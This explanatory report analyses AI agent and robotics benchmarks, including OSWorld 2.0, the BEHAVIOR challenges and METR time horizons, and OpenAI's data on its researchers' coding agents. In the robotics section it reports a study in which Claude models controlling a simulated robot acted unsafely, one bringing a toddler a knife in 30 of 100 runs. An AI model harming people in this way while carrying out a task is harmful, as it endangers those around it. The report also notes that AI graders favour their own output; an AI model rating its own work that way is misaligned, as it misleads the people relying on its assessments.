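A typical OSWorld task can be completed in as few as six actions, according to an analysis that Epoch AI cites. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, reports that agents make about 30 tool calls per task, and about 318 on a newer version with longer tasks. On a 318-step task, a small improvement in the success rate per step, from 98% to 99.5%, makes an agent about 100 times as likely to finish.

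The result for 20 steps is close to the Index's 66.3% only by coincidence. Only about 12% of OSWorld's tasks need more than 20 steps, and the formula leaves out two important features of real agents.

An agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. If a click opens the wrong menu, the agent can see this in the next screenshot and close the menu. Other mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, cannot be undone. If an agent makes mistakes on 2% of its steps, repairing half of them raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 67% to 82%. Repairs use up steps, which may be one reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained so much from a higher step limit. More steps do not always help, however, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50. Xie and colleagues found that the agents of 2024 tended to repeat the same action, so they probably recovered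 from few of their errors.

Mistakes are also not independent. An agent that misunderstands an instruction at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail, and it may misunderstand the instruction the same way next time. Agent S3, from the company Simular, completed 62.6% of OSWorld's tasks with GPT-5 when it had one attempt at each. If it had the same 62.6% chance on every attempt at every task, at least one of ten attempts would almost always succeed. With ten attempts to choose from, it completed only 69.9%. Either it failed the same tasks repeatedly, or it often chose a bad attempt over a good one.

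Failures can look more like chance when the work is repetitive. In its GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI quotes a customer who used the model on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded 95% of the time on the first attempt and 100% within three attempts. A customer's testimonial is weak evidence, but these results match what independent errors would produce. With a 5% chance of failure on each attempt, three failures in a row would happen about once in 8,000 cases.

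### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on June 26, 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI, compared with under two minutes for the students who did the original benchmark's tasks. They include submitting an expense claim and filling out a student visa application. The benchmark's makers host its 31 websites themselves, which avoids the trouble with live sites.

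Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

Agents that scored above the human baseline on the original test did badly on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to R&D World (2026). On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, according to the strict scores listed by Steel.dev. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through a task, and guessed, rather than because they had trouble with clicking or coding.

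Scores have risen quickly since. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 has a strict score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%. Steel.dev lists another Snorkel AI run of the same model at the same effort setting, with a strict score of 31.43%. An August update changed the tasks and grading, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the apparent progress since June comes from changes to the test, as it did with the original OSWorld.

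The two scores for Claude Opus 5 also show that its failed checkpoints are strongly concentrated in certain tasks. If the model had an independent 77.67% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would pass all 27 in about one task in a thousand, but it did so in 44.33% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it still passed about 60% of the checkpoints on average: (77.67 − 44.33) / 55.67.

Companies tend to publish the partial score, which is higher. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Steel.dev notes that these are partial scores on a subset of the tasks that runs offline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%, though Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its run. The strict score is more relevant to someone who wants an expense claim submitted, because a claim with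 one wrong amount may be returned. But it counts a nearly finished task the same as an untouched one, even though a person could often complete the nearly finished task in a few minutes.

### Agents' Last Exam

OSWorld 2.0 mixes everyday chores with office work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test long professional tasks that are worth paying for. It argues that high benchmark scores have not led to comparable economic use of AI in many professions, largely because the usual benchmarks do not measure such tasks.

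Experts contributed more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the agent works with real software on Windows or Linux, using both the screen and typed commands, and a grader compares the files it produces with hidden reference files. Some graders are fixed programs and others rely on a judge.

On the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 (45.9%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 53 and GPT-6 Astra passed 52. Their partial scores were between 71% and 78%, so these agents also completed much of the work in tasks they did not pass.

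Differences this small do not establish which model is best, because a pass rate near 45% on 122 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the models ran in different agent programs. The models differed more clearly in speed. Gemini 4 Carbon took almost 157 hours in total, and GPT-6 Astra took about 80.

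## Household tasks for robots

Robots have the lowest of the Index's headline scores. According to Stanford HAI, they "succeed in only 12% of real household tasks." This figure comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest held entirely in simulation, where the winning team had a full task success rate of 12.4%. The tasks are real only in the sense that they come from surveys about which chores people would like a robot to do.

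### The simulated home

The benchmark behind the contest, BEHAVIOR-1K, defines 1,000 household activities and supplies 50 simulated scenes with around 10,000 objects, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Its simulator, OmniGibson, models liquids and soft materials as well as solid objects. The 2025 challenge used three houses and 50 of the activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. People steering the robot by remote control took an average of 6.6 minutes per task and 14 minutes on the longest.

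*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes the simulated robot, a Galaxea R1 Pro, as a wheeled base with a jointed torso and two arms. Each arm has seven joints and a simple gripper, and the robot has cameras on its head and both wrists. It has no legs, but a reader could easily take the 12% for a humanoid's score because the Index turns to humanoid robots on the next page.

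The organizers gave every team 10,000 demonstrations to train on, 200 for each task, totaling more than 1,000 hours. Each team's program then had ten attempts at each task in a public test, with a time limit of twice the average human time. Only the top five teams got another ten attempts at each task in a hidden test, which produced the 12.4%. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) point out in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that the objects and the robot started in new positions, but the tasks were the same and needed mostly the same sequence of actions. The 12.4% represents 62 successes in 500 attempts at chores that the program had seen people do 200 times each.

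That figure is also the best team's score. Five of the 18 entries on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* completed no tasks in the public test.

### Partial credit and full success

Each task has a list of goals that the simulator can check. Suppose a task has four goals: the milk is in the fridge, the eggs are in the fridge, the bread is on the counter, and the fridge is closed. A robot that does everything except close the fridge meets three of the four, so its Q-score is 3 / 4 = 0.75, but it gets no credit for full task success. If a task allows several acceptable outcomes, the Q-score uses the one that the robot came closest to.

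The challenge ranks teams by average Q-score. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, scored 26.0%. Stanford HAI describes this score as completing a quarter of the objectives "at an acceptable quality," but the Q-score does not measure quality separately.

The 62 complete successes contribute 12.4 percentage points of the 26.0%, which leaves 13.6 points for the 438 failures. On average, a failed attempt met only about 16% of its goals (13.6 / 87.6), so few of the failures can have come close to succeeding. By comparison, Claude Opus 5 passed about 60% of the checkpoints in the OSWorld 2.0 tasks it failed.

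### From camera images to motor commands

The winners were three independent researchers with a budget of about $13,000. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Developers usually begin with a vision-language model, which can already recognize objects, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs camera images with the commands that moved the robot.

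The winning program takes in three camera images and the robot's joint positions, and produces 30 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement. Each command has 23 numbers for the wheels, torso, arms and grippers. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they form a plausible movement, a method known as flow matching. The robot carries out the first 26 commands, slightly sped up, and the program uses the last four as a starting point for the next set, which keeps the motion smooth.

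Because the list of 50 tasks was fixed, the team replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each task. The winning vision-language-action model therefore took no language input and could not be asked to do a task outside the list.

One problem was that different points in a task can look the same. A robot holding a radio may have just picked it up or be about to put it back. The team divided each task into 5 to 15 stages and trained the model to predict the current stage from the images. The program moved to the next stage only when at least two of the last three predictions were for that stage.

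### Why the attempts failed

The team labeled the causes of failure for 15 of the 50 tasks. About a third of the failures came from clumsily picking things up or letting go of them. In others, the robot did things in the wrong order, fell backward while squatting to reach the floor, or tried to reach through a table instead of going around it.

The demonstrations made it especially hard for the program to recover from mistakes. When an operator failed at one step, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the finished recordings show almost no errors or recoveries. If the gripper closed on empty air, the program often got stuck, because the recordings hardly ever showed a closed gripper opening without an object in it. The team added a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where it was never closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate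 on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

More training also helped. Models trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, while the same model trained on all 50 sometimes picked up objects it had dropped. Larchenko and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their program was limited mainly by too little training. If they were right, the 12.4% was partly due to a small team's budget and was likely to rise quickly.

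### Short tasks in RLBench

Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% result with results on RLBench, a test of robot arms. The best method on RLBench, EquAct, reached 89.4%, up from about 48% for the best method in 2022. Stanford HAI attributes the gap between the two benchmarks to the difference between "predictable lab settings and unpredictable household environments." But both benchmarks are simulations, so comparing them can't show how performance changes when a robot leaves the laboratory.

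The tests differ mainly in how much the robot has to do. RLBench's 18 tasks are short manipulations, such as stacking objects or operating a simple mechanism, and each comes with 100 demonstrations. A BEHAVIOR task can involve driving between rooms, handling several objects with both arms and completing steps in the right order, so an early mistake can ruin the later steps. The two scores suggest that programs had become good at single movements long before they could combine them into a chore.

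### The 2026 challenge

The next BEHAVIOR Challenge ended in November 2026, and the scores were far higher. The organizers had doubled the number of tasks to 100, added four houses, and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the average human time. The table shows hidden-test results from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and the 2025 leaderboard.

| Team | Year | Tasks | Full task success | Q-score |
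|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| The North Star (4th) | 2025 | 50 | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| The North Star (1st) | 2026 | 100 | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| IF1001 (2nd) | 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | 61.5% |
| Cyber (3rd) | 2026 | 100 | 39.6% | 59.6% |
| Anyverse (4th) | 2026 | 100 | 32.0% | 49.8% |

The North Star, which entered in 2025 as a team from Huawei, completed about six times the share of attempts that it had a year earlier. By the same calculation as before, its failed attempts also met more of their goals, about 39%, compared with 16% for the 2025 winner.

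Easier tasks explain little of the rise. He and colleagues, who entered as IF1001, report results for the old and new tasks separately. In the public test, their system completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 tasks from 2025, more than three times the 2025 winner's 11.2%, despite having a quarter less time. It completed 43.8% of attempts at the new tasks, which are shorter and take people about five minutes on average.

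Much of IF1001's success depended on tailoring the system to the contest. The basic model, trained on all 100 tasks, completed 21.3% of attempts. The team then trained add-ons for 17 groups of tasks, which raised the figure to 26.9%. The figure reached 38.1% after the team chose the best setup for each task and added specialized modules for picking, placing, opening and closing. Modules for opening and closing might help with other chores, but a setup chosen for a particular task won't help with a task outside the contest.

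The system was also inconsistent. He and colleagues took the best result that any version of the system had achieved for each starting arrangement in their earlier evaluations. By this measure, the success rate was 79.5%, almost twice that of the finished system. This figure is optimistic because repeated attempts sometimes succeed by luck, but it suggests that many failures came from unreliability rather than from chores the system could never do.

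The 2025 winners entered again and came ninth, although their program's Q-score on the 50 old tasks had risen from 26.0% to 37.1%. The program's Q-scores varied widely, from zero on eight of the 100 tasks to at least 75% on 13.

### Language models as robot controllers

For 14 of their weakest tasks, the 2025 winners used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control the robot. Astra wrote short programs that used three tools: one returned the camera images, one gave the 3D position of any point in those images, and one moved the robot toward a goal such as a new hand position. Conventional software then calculated the joint movements.

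Astra first practiced on training versions of each task. It could save a scene just before a difficult step, try the step repeatedly and write down what worked. In the test it started from a copy of its practice session but could no longer save or restore anything. Its average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 63.9%, compared with 10.8% for the team's own program. The comparison favors Astra because the team picked tasks where its program was weak and where Astra had mostly done better in trials, but this can't explain the whole 53-point gap.

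Astra could plan how to cook a brisket but needed help locating the pan. At first it had to estimate positions from the images, and its grasps missed by centimeters. The team solved this by giving it exact positions from the depth camera. Models that misread clocks also have trouble measuring things in pictures, so the same weakness may have caused Astra's missed grasps.

The method is far too slow for a home. Half of Astra's attempts took longer than 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and each attempt cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was processing, but in a real home, food on the stove would keep cooking while the robot waited for an answer.

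Other teams got similar results. He et al. describe a SenseNova system in which Astra completed 37% of the 2026 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and testing took more than 400 minutes per task. *RoboHarness* (2026) used a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on ten of the 2025 tasks and reached a Q-score of 44.5%, but a person had written the procedure for each task beforehand.

Controlling a robot can also make a model less safe. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first using written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed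 the situations to bring out failures, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such things would happen in a home. The comparison with the written versions is more informative because the models and situations were the same.

### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but everyday household chores leave no record of the motor commands a robot would need to do them. Someone usually has to produce that data on purpose, and an hour of demonstrations takes an operator at least an hour.

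The 20,000 demonstrations for the 2026 challenge total 1,950 hours, or about 81 days of nonstop movement. Companies can collect data much faster if they pay for it. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company AgiBot runs about 100 remote-controlled humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, partly to gather data. At that rate, the fleet would record 1,950 hours in little more than a day. Varied data is harder to get, and a robot learns little about other people's homes from a thousand hours in the same few rooms.

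Simulation makes data cheaper in some ways, because operators can rewind after a mistake and nothing breaks. Researchers can also repeat a test from exactly the same starting point. But simulation can be slow. When Larchenko and colleagues ran six copies of the BEHAVIOR simulator on one graphics processor, the copies together simulated only 1.11 seconds of robot time per second of real time. Even so, testing a program over 1,000 attempts cost about $300 and took 20 hours on eight machines, which would be hard to match with physical robots.

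A program can also produce its own training data. Comet, NVIDIA's team in the 2025 challenge, repeatedly trained its model on the model's own successful attempts, and IF1001 later also used recordings of Comet's successes. This method makes a program more reliable at chores it can already sometimes do, but it can't supply examples of a chore that no program has completed.

The most obvious gap in the demonstrations is the lack of examples of recovery. For a task of setting up a coffee station, Larchenko and colleagues had people take over after failures and added 70 of these recoveries to the training data. The Q-score rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, though the test was so small that chance could explain the difference. Astra may be able to provide such recoveries instead of people. It solved all the short recovery tasks the team gave it, but they had no time to train on the results.

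Ordinary video is another source of training data, and there is far more of it. IF1001 and Cyber both used world action models, which learn to predict what the robot's cameras will record next as well as what the robot should do. Much of what such a model must learn, such as how a door swings open, is visible in videos with no motor commands attached. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, leaving video out of the training hurt performance more than skipping the predictions once the robot was running. The benefit seems to come mainly from what the model learns in training, not from predicting the future before each movement.

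Companies also generate the simulated scenes. In the NVIDIA blog post *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) describes GRAIL, a system that creates objects and whole scenes for robots to train in. Docca says that simulation has long been useful for teaching robots to walk and now helps with delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

Skills a robot learns in simulation may still fail to transfer to a physical machine. Larchenko and colleagues had this problem even between two simulated setups, when skills Astra had practiced with a lighter robot base and different cameras did not transfer to the official version. A real kitchen differs from a simulation in many more ways than those two setups differed from each other.

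### Physical robots

Researchers in Shanghai tested robots on 12 tabletop tasks, including storing objects, preparing food and using tools, with 20 attempts per task for each model. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that their model succeeded in 57.9% of attempts and another model, π0.5, in 26.7%. Although these tasks are much shorter than the BEHAVIOR chores, the better model still failed more than two times in five.

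The same researchers had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. They looked at two steps where the robot had to handle the filter and had already failed once. Trying again worked in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Repeating a failed movement is a poor strategy if the filter has slipped out of place. A small added module that took account of what the robot had just done helped it recover, raising the successes to 94 and 82.

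The researchers' other results warrant some caution. They report that their complete system achieved 45.4% full task success on the public BEHAVIOR test of 2026, but Anyverse's entry, which used the same method, scored only 32.0% on the hidden test. IF1001 scored about 41% on both tests, so the hidden test was not harder for everyone. The researchers may have improved their system after the deadline, or the system may have suited the public test too closely.

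General-purpose models can direct physical robots too. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected Astra to a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid, and gave it ready-made skills such as picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered bags of coffee and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. It also used stored images of the room to fetch medicine that was out of sight. This was a demonstration with no published success rate, so it is unclear how often the robot succeeds at these tasks.

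Robots have longer track records in factories. Figure AI's humanoid, Figure 02, worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, according to Stanford HAI. The robot evidently held up well, but these totals don't show how often a person had to intervene. Loading parts in a fixed place is also closer to an RLBench task than to tidying a house.

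Much less evidence comes from homes. When the Index came out, the Norwegian company 1X had a waitlist for NEO, a household humanoid that costs about $20,000, or $499 a month. Stanford HAI warns that companies in this field mostly talk about future plans and offer little verified data on their robots' performance. Forecasts of home robots also have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

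Robots that seem to work alone may have a person steering them. The Index's list of humanoid projects includes remote-controlled systems from Toyota and SoftBank. Remote control can make a robot useful, and it produces training data, but it is evidence of the operator's abilities rather than the AI's.

The difference was still wide at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. In events that simulated home, restaurant and shop work, teams could control their robots remotely, but their scores were then halved. Most teams did so anyway, according to the Chinese-language article *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (Zhang, 2026). Unless a team wanted to avoid an embarrassing failure, this choice makes sense only if it expected its robot to earn less than half as many points on its own as it would under remote control before the penalty.

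The company Galbot nevertheless won all three events with autonomous robots. In the home event, its robot put things away, did laundry, folded clothes and interrupted its chores to collect a parcel that arrived at the door. It finished with a nearly perfect score, ahead of 15 other teams. Zhang's article reads like publicity for Galbot, and teams could prepare for the event, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots can do only 12% of household tasks.

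### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the main exception to the slow spread of robots. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025. In China, Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides, 175% more than the year before.

Driving is probably easier to automate than housework in a few ways. A car has to control little more than its speed and steering, while each command to the BEHAVIOR robot requires 23 numbers. Driving also involves avoiding contact with objects, so a car doesn't have to control how firmly it grips something fragile, such as an egg. And people already drive cars with cameras and sensors that can record what the driver saw and did.

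The cars are not fully independent either. So far, companies have mostly deployed them in places with good weather, and remote operators can take over when necessary.

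## Uneven performance in professional and research work

Most benchmarks test AI systems working alone, on tasks chosen partly because they are easy to score. In a real job, people decide which tasks to give the AI, correct its work and sometimes miss its mistakes.

### Consultants and programmers

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to write prompts.

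About half of the consultants got a task inside the frontier. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop the idea in 18 steps, such as brainstorming, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 40% higher. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

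The others got a task outside the frontier. They had to tell a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet seemed to favor one brand, but notes from staff interviews showed that the numbers were misleading. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who used GPT-4 and got the training. Perhaps the training made people trust the model more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

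The researchers designed this second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The drop therefore shows how much damage a plausible wrong answer can do, but not how often consultants encounter one. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models might well interpret the interview notes correctly.

Later studies found that even experts can misjudge where the frontier lies in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

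That result is also out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discussed how AI accelerates software developers. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also from METR, then compared the older Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Claude Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the two models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

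This pilot had a single task, and nobody worked without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps overall. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a person or a model can check any change by running the program and timing it.

### Tax, mortgages, corporate finance and law

The AI Index covers professional work with benchmarks on tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. Stanford HAI reports scores between 60% and 90% on them. The top 15 models are as little as three percentage points apart.

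The tests cover quite different tasks. TaxEval contains questions about tax, and MortgageTax requires models to extract details from images of tax documents. Finance Agent requires an agent to research companies using their public filings. LegalBench is a collection of short legal exercises, such as deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay. CorpFin contains questions about credit agreements, which are loan contracts that can run to hundreds of pages.

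Models score near the top of the range on LegalBench and much lower on CorpFin. This may be because they are better at applying a rule to a short text than at finding everything relevant in a long one. The answer to a question about a loan contract may depend on a clause in one place, a definition a hundred pages earlier and an exception in an appendix. A model that misses the exception will give a confident but wrong answer, much as GPT-4 did when it overlooked the interview notes.

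The two scores are hard to compare, though, because many LegalBench exercises have only two possible answers. Guessing earns about half the points on those, while a guess about a figure in a contract earns almost nothing. The two tests also cover different areas of law and finance. It would be more informative to ask the CorpFin questions twice, once with the whole contract and once with only the relevant pages. If the scores with only the relevant pages were close to those on LegalBench, the length of the contracts would be the main problem.

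A score of 60% or 90% is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Lawyers sometimes disagree about what a clause means. When 15 models from competing companies score within three points of each other, some of the questions they all miss may have wrong or debatable official answers.

A firm would need a model to be reliable as well as have a high average score. Stanford HAI writes that fields requiring high competency and reliability "remain a great challenge for AI models." If a loan file raises ten questions and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Someone would have to check the whole file, which would take up some of the time the model saved.

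### OpenAI's study of its own researchers

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own staff use AI. The most detailed report so far is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026. It covers the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers give parts of their work to.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Among tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%.

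The differences between kinds of work were much larger. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They did so in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. That gap is 54 points, while doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only 11 points. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, but the kind of work probably matters more than its length.

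Agents completed 25% of complex inference coding tasks without intervention. The press article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) made this result sound worse than it was by saying that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks." That 75% can include tasks that went well after a researcher corrected the agent.

Such corrections were common. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

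Researchers' accounts suggest that agents are good at working out why an experiment won't run. Several teams that used to hold office hours for such problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents appear weak at planning, since it made up only a minimal share of what they wrote, according to the September report.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that interviewees criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop." They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped come up with key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, the boundary of what agents can do in research moved noticeably between two models released in the same year.

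Researchers evidently find the agents valuable despite their faults. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but respondents would be unlikely to make it if they thought the agents produced mostly slop.

### How OpenAI estimated success and task length

In the September report, an AI program read a sample of work sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The task lengths were estimates of how long a person would have needed, and nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes it as sampling a random 2% of conversations from January through July. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' numbers are not interchangeable.

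The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose the program can't classify 30 of every 100 tasks and finds that 46% of the other 70 succeeded. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. Failure seems more likely to go unnoticed than success, because an agent can produce code that looks finished but breaks a week later.

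Another problem with the trend, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. In a hypothetical example, researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks throughout. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. If monitoring's share grows to half, the overall rate rises by 16 points to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

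The 46% may also understate the improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level tasks. To separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks, OpenAI would have to give the old and new agents the same tasks. It could also report the trend for each kind of work, using the categories it already has from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks.

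Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take. Claude can therefore lead a task even when a researcher intervenes, which would keep the task from counting as a success in OpenAI's data. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the 26%.

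Language models that grade work tend to favor their own output. This bias is a reason for caution about any study in which AI grades AI, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A model that misses the flaws in its own report may also miss them in a similar report from another model.

### Open-ended research

AI research is a useful place to look for the frontier because it combines work that computers can check with work they can't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) concluded from early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate this research.

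Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central question from each of two papers that were still unpublished, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' newsletter post about the study, points out that benchmarks of AI research are limited to narrow tasks with easily verifiable results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival approach to their own question, though they also know the subject far better than most reviewers would.

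In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested models on both checkable and open-ended work, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

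People at METR or elsewhere judged the quality of the work in both tasks, and others might have judged it differently. But the score of zero for the test designs is hard to explain by taste alone, and METR's staff were well placed to judge them because they regularly design tests of AI.

Newsroom America suggests that reinforcement learning helps explain the pattern. This is one way companies improve models. A model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The method works well when a computer can check a solution immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right.

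AI-generated work needs checking even in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The model can produce papers faster than people can read them, so checking may become the slowest part of the work.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

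METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Then it runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope β measures how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

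From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America mistakenly says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Many people have extrapolated the trend. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, called METR's measure the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs," as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

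The writer Ramez Naam objects to this use of the measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the forecasts with OpenAI's new data and with similar data that Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates that a forecast based on METR's chart would put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam's calculations give a horizon of roughly 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the forecast is 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when each company's data is matched to its own models.

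Naam concludes that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that the gap is growing. Benchmark makers need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, so they choose unusually tidy ones. Naam doesn't blame METR for this and notes that it knows about the gap and is trying to narrow it.

### Checking Naam's numbers

The 26.7-hour figure is a time horizon estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not a METR measurement. The estimate depends on the past relationship between index scores and time horizons continuing to hold. The 33 is a better guide than the 133 because it compares like with like. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google, as one critic of Naam suggested, but that can't explain a gap between OpenAI's models and OpenAI's own work.

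The internal horizon is easier to check. If METR's curve also fits OpenAI's data, two success rates are enough to calculate the horizon. The table uses each band's geometric midpoint as the length of its tasks, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours (OpenAI) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours (OpenAI) | 13% | 35% |
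| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

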